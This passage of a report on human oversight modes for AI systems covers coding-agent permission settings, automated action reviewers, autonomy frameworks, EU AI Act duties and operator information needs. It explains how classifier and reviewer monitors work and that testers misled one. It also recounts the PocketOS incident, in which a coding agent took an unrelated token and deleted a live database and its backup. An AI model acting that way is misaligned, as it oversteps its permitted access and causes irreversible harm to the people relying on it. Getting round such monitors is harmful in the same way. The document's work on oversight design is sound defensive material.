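Selective approval and exception handling also fit badly on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, because the scale describes how a person and a computer handle one decision, and both modes send different cases to different levels. At level 9, which sounds like exception handling, the computer acts first and then decides whether to tell the person. A system that refers a case should instead hold it until the person answers.

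Feng and colleagues order their five roles differently from the modes here. A collaborator can take over the agent's work at any time, and a consultant can pause it and ask for changes, so both resemble people watching a system run. The approver comes later on their scale because the agent contacts that user less often, but for the actions on the approver's list, approval is a stricter check than watching. The approver approves only those actions, although the name suggests someone who approves everything.

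Sharma and Pursiainen's fourth mode, "human in command", covers setting goals, safety limits and thresholds for escalation. They recommend it for crises, where the choices are political and ethical as well as technical. Someone has to set goals and limits whichever other mode is in use, so this mode isn't a further step on the scale from more checking to less.

### Permission settings in two coding agents

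AI coding agents edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer, and their permission settings show these modes in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six settings for its agent, Claude Code:

| Setting | What runs without asking | Nearest operating mode |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files | Full oversight of changes |
| Accept edits | Reading, editing files and common file commands | Selective approval |
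| Plan | Reading and some exploratory commands, with edits blocked until the user approves a plan | Approval of a plan, then another mode |
| Auto | Everything, subject to checks by a second AI model | Exception handling only |
| Don't ask | Tools approved in advance, with everything else refused | None, because nobody is there to ask |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | None, unless someone is watching |

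Auto mode checks each action against a series of steps and applies the first one that fits. It starts with the user's rules, which can allow the action, forbid it or require a prompt. If no rule applies, the agent can read files and edit them in the working folder, with a few exceptions. A second model, called the classifier, reviews nearly everything else. By default, it blocks actions such as releasing software to customers, deleting cloud storage in bulk or overwriting a project's shared history. The classifier normally doesn't receive the contents of files and web pages that the agent has read, so hostile text in them can't manipulate it directly.

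Actions that the classifier approves run without an answer from the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in total, Anthropic's software goes back to asking the user. In an unattended run there may be no one to ask, so the blocked action doesn't run and the agent carries on with other work. The software also blocks an action if the classifier fails to give a verdict.

Users can also tell the agent in conversation not to do something, and the classifier treats that instruction as a reason to block the action. But the software may drop the instruction when it shortens a long session, so an operator relying on it may have less control than they think. Anthropic recommends a written rule for anything that needs a firm guarantee.

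According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, users originally had to switch auto mode on, but recent versions start in it for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Organisations using Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, still start in Manual. Anthropic warns that auto mode doesn't guarantee safety and shouldn't replace review of sensitive operations. The new default probably matters more than the list of settings, because a programmer who never opens the menu now starts under exception handling instead of something close to full oversight.

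OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two separate settings for the company's agent, Codex. The "sandbox mode" determines what Codex can technically do, such as which folders it can change and whether it can reach the internet, and the "approval policy" determines when it must ask for permission. Claude Code's main settings partly combine the two. By default, Codex can read, edit and run commands inside the project folder, but it needs approval to edit files elsewhere or use the network.

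By default, approval requests go to the user, who can send eligible ones to a reviewer agent instead. The reviewer lets low-risk and medium-risk actions proceed where policy allows, requires enough user authorisation for high-risk ones, and refuses critical ones. If the reviewer fails or runs out of time, the action doesn't run. Some requests still go directly to the user; OpenAI's example is permission to control other apps on the computer.

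Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, show how much automatic review reduces the user's workload. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. Under manual approval, the other 720 would each have interrupted a user. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of them and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of the refused cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

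The fall from 720 interruptions to 3 measures convenience, not the reviewer's accuracy. In tests on artificial cases, the reviewer refused 90.3% of those in which an agent overstepped, for example by weakening security or doing something irreversible. It never sees actions inside the sandbox, and testers found ways to mislead it. Trębacz and colleagues say users shouldn't treat the reviewer as a guarantee of security.

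The case for automatic review rests partly on how people behave when they must approve too many requests. Some switched to full access, which removes the sandbox and the prompts. A sizable minority of OpenAI's users had given standing approval to every command beginning with "python", which lets the agent run almost any Python program. These users appear to be under selective approval but have removed most of its protection. Automatic review looks better compared with these habits than it would compared with a careful human approver, but careful human approval of 720 requests may not be realistic.

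### What a single scale leaves out

Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, who write on the ethics of AI, object that a single scale of autonomy does not show which function a system has automated or account for how people make sense of a situation.

Codex illustrates the first complaint. A user can set it never to ask for approval and either restrict it to reading files or give it full access to the computer. A scale based on how often a person approves something would put both setups at the same level, although only the second lets the agent change or delete files. Feng and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which two agents at different levels carry similar risks. One can earn money on its own, while the other needs a single approval from its user. If the user gives that approval easily, the lower level offers little extra safety.

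A single scale can also miss the number of agents. *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (Osmani, 2026) argues that debates about coding agents confuse how far one agent may go alone with how well a person can coordinate many, and it proposes a separate axis for each. If one agent asks for five approvals an hour, a hundred such agents ask for 500, or about one every seven seconds. An operator can't keep up with that rate, even though each agent is still in the same mode.

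The usual reply is to set modes for each function and each action, not for a system as a whole. Sharma and Pursiainen say that one piece of infrastructure may need to run several modes at once, or switch between them. Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues (2026), in *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering*, make the same idea formal:

AutonomyLevel = f(Task, Context, CollaborationPattern)

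The same AI agent can have a different level for each task, depending on the setting and the rules for working together. Hasan and colleagues define the levels by four kinds of authority: carrying out a task, dividing it into parts, starting new tasks, and reorganising how the people and agents work together. An agent might be free to run software tests but not to decide that new tests are needed. Their evidence so far is one worked illustration with a tool for analysing software requirements. It shows that the scheme can describe a real system, but not that teams who use it make fewer mistakes.

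This reply largely answers the first complaint, but a detailed scheme can still group consent and exception together. Hasan and colleagues match their middle level, the "delegated executor", to levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, so an agent at that level might wait for a yes or might act unless someone stops it. Anyone using such a scheme should therefore record what happens by default for each class of action, as well as the level.

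The second complaint is harder to answer by adding settings. Parasuraman and colleagues observe that automation "changes human activity and can impose new coordination demands on the human operator". Suppose the invoice system selects which documents to show and leaves out an earlier invoice for the same goods. The clerk reads everything on the screen and approves the duplicate. Every setting is correct and the clerk could have refused, but the system had already shaped the decision by automatically selecting what the clerk saw.

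EASA also says that a human "in the loop" needs a workable role, with suitable training, alerts and means of recovery. Sharma and Pursiainen explain why this is difficult in a crisis. AI may fail in conditions unlike its training data, when people's ability to interpret context is most valuable, but stress and a flood of alerts also make people's judgement worse then. Sharma and Pursiainen recommend investing in simulations and exercises, which seems right, because people who have never practised taking over can make little use of permission to do so.

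Finer settings can make the operator's task harder. A clerk who approves large payments, watches small ones and handles flagged refunds has to remember which will go ahead without a response. Claude Code shows its current setting in a status bar, which helps when one setting covers the whole session. When several modes run at once, the screen should show whether each case is waiting for a response or will go ahead without one.

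## Choosing the target mode for a task

A company can choose an operating mode for each class of action in six steps:

1. Split the work into classes of action.
2. For each class, assess how much harm an error could do, whether anyone could reverse it, how soon the harm would occur, how easily someone could detect the error, and how many cases there are.
3. Rule out modes that are too loose for an action with those properties.
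4. Rule out modes that the law forbids.
5. Compare the costs of the modes that remain.
6. Record the decision, its owner and its expiry date.

Costs come late in the procedure because a comparison of average costs can make a dangerous mode look cheap.

### Splitting the work

Zeltser (2026), in *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, gives security teams a table for recording these decisions, with one row for each workflow. The main example is an AI agent that removes phishing emails from staff mailboxes. In a summary for SANS, a security training organisation, Zeltser sorts what agents do into five classes, because mistakes in each have different costs:

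- Read: a mistake leaves the data unchanged but may expose it.
- Write: people may be able to repair the data, at a cost.
- Send: nobody can unsend a message.
- Spend: an agent can use up a budget before anyone notices.
- Delete: the loss may be permanent.

The phishing agent could therefore read every mailbox alone, while a person approves each deletion.

These classes are a good start but too coarse for the invoice company, where nearly everything risky counts as spending. Paying a regular supplier $200 is much safer than paying $90,000 into a bank account the supplier supposedly opened last week. The company could split payments by amount and by whether the bank details have changed. It should stop splitting a group of payments once all the parts would get the same mode.

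### Assessing each class

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, sets a maximum level of autonomy for each action in software security. The rule uses five criteria:

- Consequence: how severe the harm is if the action is wrong.
- Reversibility: whether someone can undo the action, and how quickly.
- Time-criticality: whether the decision has to come sooner than a competent person could review it.
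- Verifiability: whether there is an independent check for the kind of error in question.
- Adversarial exposure: whether an attacker can influence the inputs, or the action changes the AI system or its safeguards.

Ghanem considers reversibility the most important criterion. Ghanem also counts volume as a reason for more autonomy, though not as a criterion, when there are so many cases that human reviewers would approve them without properly checking them. The table simplifies the rule and gives the nearest operating mode for each level.

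| Maximum level | Conditions | Nearest operating mode |
|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | Fast automatic undo, low consequence, a strong independent check and low exposure to attackers | None, as people learn of the action afterwards or not at all |
| Bounded autonomy | Either no time for human review, plus easy undo or a strong check, or all but one of the conditions for full autonomy | Monitored operation or exception handling, with audits |
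| Approved autonomy | High consequence or hard to undo, with enough time for review | Full oversight |
| Advisory | A weak check, with high consequence or high exposure to attackers | None, as a person decides and acts |

Suppose the invoice company applies this rule to small payments to regular suppliers. One error does little harm, and software has a strong check because it can compare each invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record. But fraudsters can send fake invoices, and a bank transfer is hard to recall. Small payments therefore fail two of the conditions for full autonomy, and a clerk would have to approve every one.

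The company could change this by holding each payment until the end of the day, so that a clerk can cancel it. Only the exposure to fraudsters would then count against more autonomy, and small payments would arguably qualify for bounded autonomy. Zeltser recommends a similar change for the phishing agent, which could move messages to a recoverable quarantine instead of deleting them. In both cases, the company can use a looser mode after changing only the process, not the AI. The hold helps only if someone finds the error before the payment leaves, so the company should compare the length of the hold with how long it usually takes to discover a mistake.

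Changing a supplier's bank details is much more dangerous. A false request can redirect every later payment, and nothing in the request proves who sent it. Under Ghanem's rule the system may only advise, and a clerk should phone the supplier before making the change.

Ghanem leaves the thresholds for "low" and "high" to the person accountable for the system, so two companies could apply the rule to the same action and get different answers. The rule could also allow bounded autonomy for an irreversible action that was urgent and had a strong check, even though Ghanem defines that level as covering only reversible actions. Following the definition is safer. Elsewhere, Ghanem advises making an irreversible action unavailable to the system if it can't wait for approval.

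Some decisions stay with people at every level, including whether to change the system's requirements, widen its limits, replace its model or switch off a safeguard.

Verifiability is the easiest criterion to overestimate, because a second AI model may have the same blind spots as the first. Ghanem measures this with a ratio, ρ:

ρ = share of the system's own errors that the check misses ÷ share of independently planted errors that it misses

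If ρ is 1, the check works as well on the system's own errors as on anyone else's. If a second model misses 10% of the errors that the invoice company plants but 40% of those the first model makes, ρ is 4. On a day when the first model makes 200 errors, the company would expect the second model to miss 20, based on the planted errors, but it would miss 80.

Ghanem expects ρ to exceed 1 when both models come from the same family. Studies of AI-written programs and of models judging other models support this, but nobody has tested it across building, defending and attacking software. Fixed rules avoid this problem for the errors they cover. For example, a rule that matches invoices to purchase orders doesn't share a language model's weaknesses, but it can't check whether the company needed the goods.

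### Why irreversible actions need their own limit

On April 24, 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) reconstructs the incident from a public post by the founder, Jeremy Crane, and an interview. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and Crane had given it a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing.

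The agent found that its credentials didn't match and chose to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a way to do this and found an access token in an unrelated file. The token gave it full control over PocketOS's storage at its hosting provider, Railway. The volume had the same name in the test and live systems, and Railway's interface didn't require confirmation. The agent deleted the live database and its backup in nine seconds.

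Customers lost access to reservations and new sign-ups. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) puts the outage at 30 hours. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* reports that PocketOS eventually got the data back, but cautions that some details come from the agent's own explanation and may be unreliable.

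Monitored operation would not have helped, since Crane was at the computer while this happened and nobody can notice, understand and stop a deletion in nine seconds. Crane had also put explicit safety rules in the project's configuration, but these didn't help either.

The PocketOS incident also shows why companies should classify actions by their effects. "Routine work in the test system", a class that sounds safe, came to include deleting a live database. Under Ghanem's rule, a person should approve each such deletion because its consequences are serious, it is hard to undo and it isn't urgent.

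Even with an approval step, a tired programmer who saw only the volume's name could have assumed it was the test copy and clicked yes. PocketOS would have had better protection from a token that couldn't delete anything, a delay before Railway erased the data, or a backup that the agent couldn't reach. A company should apply limits like these to irreversible actions whatever mode the agent otherwise runs in. They cause little inconvenience, because most programmers rarely need to delete a live database.

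### Legal limits

The EU's AI Act sets oversight duties for systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people assigned to oversight must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

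- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

Oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. A provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to carry out.

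Article 14 doesn't generally require full oversight, and Sharma and Pursiainen point out that the Act does not prohibit fully automated operation. A bank could probably run a credit-scoring system under exception handling if its staff could understand, override and stop the system. A bank whose staff approve every score could still fall short if they have no way to interpret the scores.

The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This amounts to full oversight with two operators. The two-person rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

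None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, and sets these dates:

| Type of high-risk system | When Article 14 applies |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring | December 2, 2027 |
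| Products under the EU safety laws in Annex I, and their safety components | August 2, 2028 |
| Systems already on the market or in use before the relevant date | Only if their design changes significantly afterwards |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | August 2, 2030 at the latest |

A company that buys a hiring system in early 2027 might therefore avoid the duties for years, then become subject to them after a major redesign. It would do better to check now whether the system allows the oversight that Article 14 describes, because adding a safe way to stop or override a system later can be expensive.

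The invoice system probably isn't high-risk under the Act. Other laws may still limit the choice of mode. For example, Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already restricts some decisions about individuals made solely by automated means.

### Comparing the costs

Once a company has ruled out unsafe and illegal modes, it can compare the costs of the rest. Let c be the average cost of a wrong invoice decision that nobody catches. The figures from the earlier example, all made up, give these daily costs:

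| | Cost of review | Uncaught errors | Total daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | $0 | 200 | 200c |
| Exception handling only | $2,000 | 74 | $2,000 + 74c |
| Full oversight | $20,000 | 40 | $20,000 + 40c |

The 74 uncaught errors under exception handling are the 60 that the system never flags and 14 that clerks miss among the flagged invoices.

Exception handling costs $2,000 more than no review and catches 126 more errors, or about $16 per extra error. Full oversight costs a further $18,000 and catches another 34, or about $529 each. Exception handling is therefore cheapest if an uncaught error costs between about $16 and $529. Below that range, no review is cheapest, and above it, full oversight is.

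The result depends heavily on how well the system flags its errors. In the next table, the system still flags 500 invoices a day, but the share of errors among them changes.

| Share of errors that the system flags | Uncaught errors under exception handling | Exception handling is cheapest when c is |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 38 | above $12 |
| 70% | 74 | $16 to $529 |
| 50% | 110 | $22 to $257 |
| 30% | 146 | $37 to $170 |

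Suppose an uncaught error costs $300. If the system flags 70% of errors, exception handling costs $24,200 a day and full oversight costs $32,000. If it flags only 50%, exception handling costs $35,000, more than full oversight. The clerks might not notice the drop, because they would still get 500 invoices a day and the extra errors would be in invoices they never open. The company needs to audit a sample of unflagged invoices to detect the change. It can also adjust the threshold for flagging, which changes both the workload and the number of missed errors.

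Full oversight also depends on clerks catching 80% of errors, which is doubtful. Ghanem argues that approving every action at high volume makes people complacent, and that auditing a sample of well-limited actions can catch more errors. In this example, if clerks reading 10,000 invoices a day caught fewer than 63% of the errors, full oversight would miss more errors than exception handling while costing ten times as much to staff. The company should measure the clerks' catch rate before paying for 63 of them.

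The calculation leaves out late-payment fees, correct invoices that clerks wrongly reject, and the damage to clerks' skills if they stop doing routine work. A company could add the first two fairly easily. The third is harder to price, but Ghanem suggests scheduling regular practice without the AI, which has a known cost.

### When an average hides a catastrophe

An average can also hide the errors that matter most. Suppose that 99,999 of every 100,000 errors cost $50 each, and the remaining one costs $5 million because the company pays a fraudster. The average is about $100 per error. Based on that average, exception handling looks best because it costs $9,400 a day, compared with $20,000 for no review and $24,000 for full oversight.

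But with 74 uncaught errors a day, the company would lose $5 million about once every four years. A loss that a large company could treat as a business expense could bankrupt a small one. Full oversight would only lengthen the interval to about seven years. These estimates assume that the system flags the catastrophic error as often as any other, but it may well do worse on a kind of fraud it has never seen.

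Limiting automation for the dangerous class of invoices works better. If clerks approve all 800 invoices above $5,000 and the system flags 5% of the others, review costs $3,440 a day. That is $1,440 more than exception handling alone, but a clerk sees every payment above $5,000 before it goes out. Clerks would still miss some errors, so the company might want two people to approve its largest payments.

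*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) addresses the same problem in risk scores. It rates an AI agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, such as reversibility and "blast radius" (how many people a failure could affect). A single 3 puts the agent in the highest of three risk tiers, even if the other eleven scores are 1s and the average is only 1.17.

This rule stops a serious risk from disappearing into an average, but it could also put many agents in the top tier. Liu and colleagues say the average helps separate low risk from medium risk, but under their published conditions it never changes the tier, because an average can't reach 1.5 unless at least one score is 2 or more. A company that uses the framework should look at which dimensions scored 3, since an agent that handles sensitive data needs different limits from one that can't undo its actions.

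### Recording the decision

Zeltser's matrix has one column that names the workflow and five that record decisions about it. Zeltser wrote it for security teams but says other departments can use the same columns, including for agents that pay invoices. The table shows an invented row for the invoice company, with the matrix's columns shown as rows.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Workflow | Paying supplier invoices |
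| Autonomy | Read invoices and orders: Independent. Pay up to $5,000 into a known account: Conditional. Make any other payment: Supervised. Change bank details: Advisory |
| Accountable person | Head of accounts payable |
| Gate | A clerk approves flagged payments and all those above $5,000 or to new accounts, and can cancel any payment until 5 p.m. |
| Residual risk | Wrong payments that the system doesn't flag, limited by the $5,000 cap and the hold until 5 p.m. |
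| Reevaluation trigger | A new model version, an error rate above 1% in the audit sample, or June 30, 2027 |

The autonomy entries come from Zeltser's five levels. Manual leaves all the work to people. Advisory limits the AI to making recommendations, which people then carry out if they agree. Supervised requires someone's approval before the system does anything, which is full oversight. Conditional lets the system deal with ordinary cases inside fixed limits, while staff take the exceptions. Independent needs nobody during the work itself, though someone checks the results afterwards. The scale has no separate level for monitored operation, so a company that wants someone to watch payments as they happen should write that under "Gate".

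Because the decision has an expiry date, someone has to review it even if nothing has gone wrong. Zeltser also recommends stating in advance what would make the company reduce an agent's autonomy, such as two wrongly removed messages in a quarter for the phishing agent. A major change to the model should also prompt a review, because the company based the agent's autonomy on how the old model performed. The row should include the location of the evidence the company needs before increasing autonomy.

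Zeltser says the company must enforce each row in the table through permission settings, or through manual checks where the software can't do it. The table alone doesn't stop an agent from doing anything. PocketOS had written rules, but its agent could still use a token that allowed it to break them.

Zeltser cites a 2026 SANS survey in which 41% of organisations used generative AI for security work under a strict policy and 39% used it informally with no policy.

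### How companies choose in practice

Salgado-Criado (2025), in *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed ten executives in Spain between March and May 2023. They worked in service industries and used AI for tasks such as setting hotel prices, forecasting demand for flights and managing bank risk. Their choices depended on much the same properties as the procedure above:

- Significance: they wanted more human involvement where a decision mattered more, especially if it was irreversible.
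- Frequency: if many cases needed a person, they put people directly into the decision process and had someone else oversee that process.
- Speed: they watched slow systems on dashboards and adjusted them by hand, but used automatic alarms and containment for fast ones.
- Volume: a hotel chain may set a price every day for each room type, rate and future date, so a person looks at a particular price only if the system flags it.

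Accountability also influenced the choice. Every company assigned oversight to a person, even where AI made all the decisions, mainly because someone had to answer for the results. That is a reason to name someone, but the person named may still be unable to catch errors. Salgado-Criado also found that companies checked many cases in detail at first, then moved to summary figures as a model proved reliable. At that stage, analysts may trust the model too much.

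One bank's software classified a customer's sarcastic complaint, "You must be proud of what you just did", as joyful. A person reading the message would probably spot the error at once, but a dashboard of average customer sentiment would hide this kind of mistake.

Ten interviews can suggest how managers think, but not how common each practice is. Only the bank executives reported responsibility for uses that the AI Act treats as high-risk, and the interviews took place before companies widely used AI agents.

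In a survey of US executives published in September 2026, the accounting and consulting firm KPMG found that 49% of organisations had defined high-risk situations in which AI may not make decisions alone. It also found that 62% were building, testing or deploying agents, and that 73% of leaders were confident they could manage AI risks at scale. If the same executives answered the questions about high-risk situations and confidence, at least 24% were confident even though their organisations hadn't defined any such situations. Some of these organisations may use AI only for low-risk work, but others probably haven't done the first step of the procedure.

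The share of organisations that require people to validate agents' outputs rose from 22% in early 2025 to 63% a year later, according to KPMG. But validation often covers only the result. KPMG's *AI Quarterly Q2 2026 Pulse Survey* (2026) covered 204 leaders at US organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion. The most popular way to reduce the risks of agents, favoured by 52%, was to have a person validate outputs without overseeing each of the agent's actions.

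Validating outputs works well for a report or code that nobody has used yet. It would not have saved PocketOS's database, because the agent deleted it before there was a result to validate. Companies that choose this approach still need separate limits on what an agent can delete, send or spend during the task.

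## Working out what information operators need in each mode

Validating an output, like every other duty in the four modes, depends on information that someone has to supply. It is tempting to take the data a company already collects and put them on a dashboard. Operators will usually get a more useful screen if its designers start from the operators' decisions and work backwards:

1. List the decisions that the operator makes in the mode.
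2. For each decision, write down what the operator has to perceive, understand and anticipate.
3. Work out how much time the operator has.
4. Check that the company can supply the information within that time.

### From decisions to information

Step 2 relies on the idea of situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and anticipating what comes next. Mica Endsley, an American engineer who studied pilots, described three levels in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995):

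- Level 1, perception: the operator notices the relevant facts, such as the bank account on an invoice.
- Level 2, comprehension: the operator works out what the facts mean together. A new account and an unusually large bill may indicate fraud.
- Level 3, projection: the operator anticipates what will happen next. The money will leave this evening, and the company may not get it back.

Each level builds on the ones below it. A clerk can't suspect fraud without noticing the account number, and even after reading it may not realise that it is new. The screen can help by showing that the supplier's account changed yesterday, so the clerk doesn't have to remember the old one.

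Suppose the invoice company holds every payment until 5 p.m. while a clerk watches the system work. This is monitored operation, and the clerk has at least three decisions to make.

| Decision | Perceive | Understand | Anticipate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel one payment? | The invoice, the order, the delivery record and the bank account | Whether the company ordered and received these goods | When the money will leave, and whether the bank could return it |
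| Pause all payments? | Today's number and value of payments, beside those of a normal day | Whether a rise comes from month-end bills or from a fault | How many wrong payments will leave before someone finds the cause |
| Ask a colleague for help? | The number of suspicious payments waiting | Whether one clerk can review them all | Which ones will leave before anyone reads them |

Operators deciding whether to pause everything need totals and a comparison with normal days. Even a detailed list of individual payments does little to help with that decision, but a graph of daily totals wouldn't reveal an individual payment to a fraudster.

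For the time available, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, use a simple calculation called the Last Time To Decide:

last time to decide = deadline − time the action needs to take effect

Their example is an overloaded power line, which heats up and expands until it disconnects automatically. An operator has to start a remedy early enough for it to take effect before the line disconnects.

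If the invoice company takes four minutes to cancel a payment, a clerk must decide by 4:56 p.m. to meet a 5:00 deadline. A clerk who needs six minutes to review the invoice must have the documents by 4:50. An alarm at 4:55 would come before the deadline but leave too little time for the review.

### What an AI agent should show about itself

An operator who works with an AI agent has to follow the agent as well as the work. Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory adapted Endsley's levels for this purpose in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency* (2014). Their model sorts what an agent's display should show into three levels:

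- Level 1: what the agent is doing and trying to achieve, including its current plan.
- Level 2: why it is doing this, including the constraints it took into account.
- Level 3: what it expects to happen, how uncertain it is, and how the plan could fail.

The invoice system might show that it is about to pay a supplier $4,000 (level 1), that the invoice matches an order and a delivery (level 2), and that there is a 3% chance that the invoice is a duplicate (level 3). The last figure helps only if it is accurate, meaning that about three in every hundred invoices given a 3% chance turn out to be duplicates.

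Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested the model in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. Thirty participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles in a simulation. For each mission, an agent recommended a main plan and a backup, and the participant chose between them. In three of every eight missions, the main plan was wrong because the agent had not accounted for outside information, such as the commander's intent.

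Each participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. The first showed the agent's plans, the second added its reasoning, and the third also showed its uncertainty. Participants chose the right plan more often when the display showed more information. Neither their workload nor their response time increased, although earlier studies had found that transparency increased both.

This is good evidence that seeing an agent's reasons and uncertainty can help someone decide whether to accept its recommendation. But the agent was wrong far more often than most systems that companies deploy, which probably kept participants alert to errors. They also considered one mission at a time, so the result applies more directly to full oversight than to monitored operation, where an operator may have to follow dozens of actions at once.

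Other experiments had mostly similar results. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews them and reports promising effects on situation awareness and performance, generally without extra workload.

### Available, noticed and correctly interpreted

Information can exist somewhere in a company without helping the operator. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe monitoring as a search for cues that something is wrong. The operator gathers evidence from these cues and steps in when there is enough of it. This works only under three conditions:

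- The information is available. The operator can reach the relevant cues in time, and they are not hidden, late or scattered across several systems.
- The operator notices it. A crowded screen, too many alerts, too little time or poor training can all prevent this.
- The operator interprets it correctly. Clear standards for what counts as a problem help, as do training and feedback on how earlier cases turned out.

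Endsley's first level combines the first two conditions, but separating them is useful because they need different fixes. If clerks miss duplicate invoices because they can't open last month's payments, they need access to the records. If the earlier payment is on the screen but clerks overlook it, they need a better layout. If they see it but assume it was for a separate delivery, they need training or a clearer label.

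Gaube and colleagues give the example of an AI system that scores recorded job interviews from 0 to 100. The system transcribes each recording before scoring it. Poor sound causes mistakes in the transcript, especially for applicants whose first language isn't English, and these mistakes can lower the score. A hiring manager who sees only a score of 55 can't tell whether the candidate was weak or the recording was poor.

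Their design therefore gives the manager warnings about sound quality and transcription errors. It gives a technician a different screen, which tracks scores across groups of applicants, because a manager who considers one applicant at a time can't tell whether the system is marking down a whole group.

According to Gaube and colleagues, an operator who knows that something is wrong also needs the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, and a feasible way to do so. Their framework came out of a 2025 research seminar, and they tried it on four example cases, including hiring and air traffic control. They found gaps in those designs, such as two people who could each assume that the other was responsible. They have not yet shown that operators catch more errors when a company uses the framework.

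### What each mode requires

The table applies the method to the four modes.

| Mode and main decision | Perceive | Understand | Anticipate | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full oversight: is this output right? | The output and the original evidence for the case | Whether the evidence supports the output, without relying on the AI's account of it | What will happen after approval or refusal | As long as the case can wait |
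| Selective approval: should the system take this action? | The exact action and its target | The scope of the action, including anything else it will change | The consequences, and whether anyone can undo them | Until the delay holds up other work |
| Monitored operation: should I step in? | The state of the system, and what it intends to do next | Whether trends are normal, and how close they are to a limit | What will happen if nobody acts | Until the last time to decide, which may be seconds away |
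| Exception handling only: how should I settle this case, and are there others I should have seen? | The history of the case, and aggregate data on cases nobody saw | Why the case reached a person, and whether unflagged errors are becoming more common | What will happen to the case if it waits, and how many errors are getting through | Until the case's own deadline, and days or weeks for the aggregate data |

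Under full oversight, operators need enough information to check the system's work independently. If the invoice system gives the clerk only a summary of each invoice, the clerk can check that the summary makes sense but not that it is true. To check that, the clerk needs the invoice, the order, the delivery record and earlier payments to the same supplier. Designers can test the screen by listing the errors the system is most likely to make and asking whether a careful person could find each one from the information shown.

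Under selective approval, information about what an action will do matters more. To be useful, an approval request at PocketOS would have needed to show, along with the storage volume's name, that the volume held the live database and its backup, that customers were using it, and that the deletion would take effect immediately.

In monitored operation, operators need information about how conditions are likely to change. A grid operator needs to see the load on a line together with the line's limit, because the load alone doesn't show whether there is a problem. Mussi and colleagues also list forecasts of supply and demand, planned maintenance, and which remedies are available, since some equipment needs time to cool down before it can switch again. The operator should also see the AI's next planned action, or they will learn of a bad decision only from its effects.

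Under exception handling, the operator hasn't followed the case and has to reconstruct it from the referral, so the referral must contain much more than an alarm. Even good referrals don't show the errors that the system fails to flag, such as the invoice system's 60 wrong invoices a day. Someone has to estimate that number from an audit sample and watch for changes.

Gaube and colleagues call this work "systemic oversight", as opposed to the real-time oversight of single outputs. It can take weeks because one bad day would mean little. If the company audited 200 unflagged invoices a day, it would expect only one or two errors in each batch. The company has to assign someone to study these figures, though not necessarily the clerk who handles the exceptions.

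### Air traffic control as a detailed case

Air traffic controllers guide the aircraft in a section of airspace called a sector. They must keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, and they have to make decisions while the aircraft keep moving. According to *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), current software predicts flight paths and identifies possible conflicts, but doesn't suggest what to do about them.

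Suppose an AI agent proposes a clearance, which is an instruction to an aircraft to change its height or heading. For the decision to accept it, the controller needs to:

- perceive the positions, heights, speeds and headings of the aircraft involved
- understand which other aircraft matter, and whether the clearance solves one conflict by creating another
- anticipate whether the aircraft will stay apart if the wind changes, a pilot responds late or the radio fails
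- do all this while there is still room to turn or climb.

The controller's needs would change with the mode:

| Mode | What the agent would do | What the controller would need most |
|---|---|---|
| Full oversight | Propose every clearance | The traffic that affects this aircraft, from a source other than the agent |
| Selective approval | Issue routine clearances and ask about the rest | The effect of the clearance on other aircraft and on neighbouring sectors |
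| Monitored operation | Issue every clearance | The agent's plans for all aircraft, and how close any two will come |
| Exception handling only | Ask for help when it can't find a safe plan | The conflict, what the agent has already told the pilots, and the rest of the traffic in the sector |

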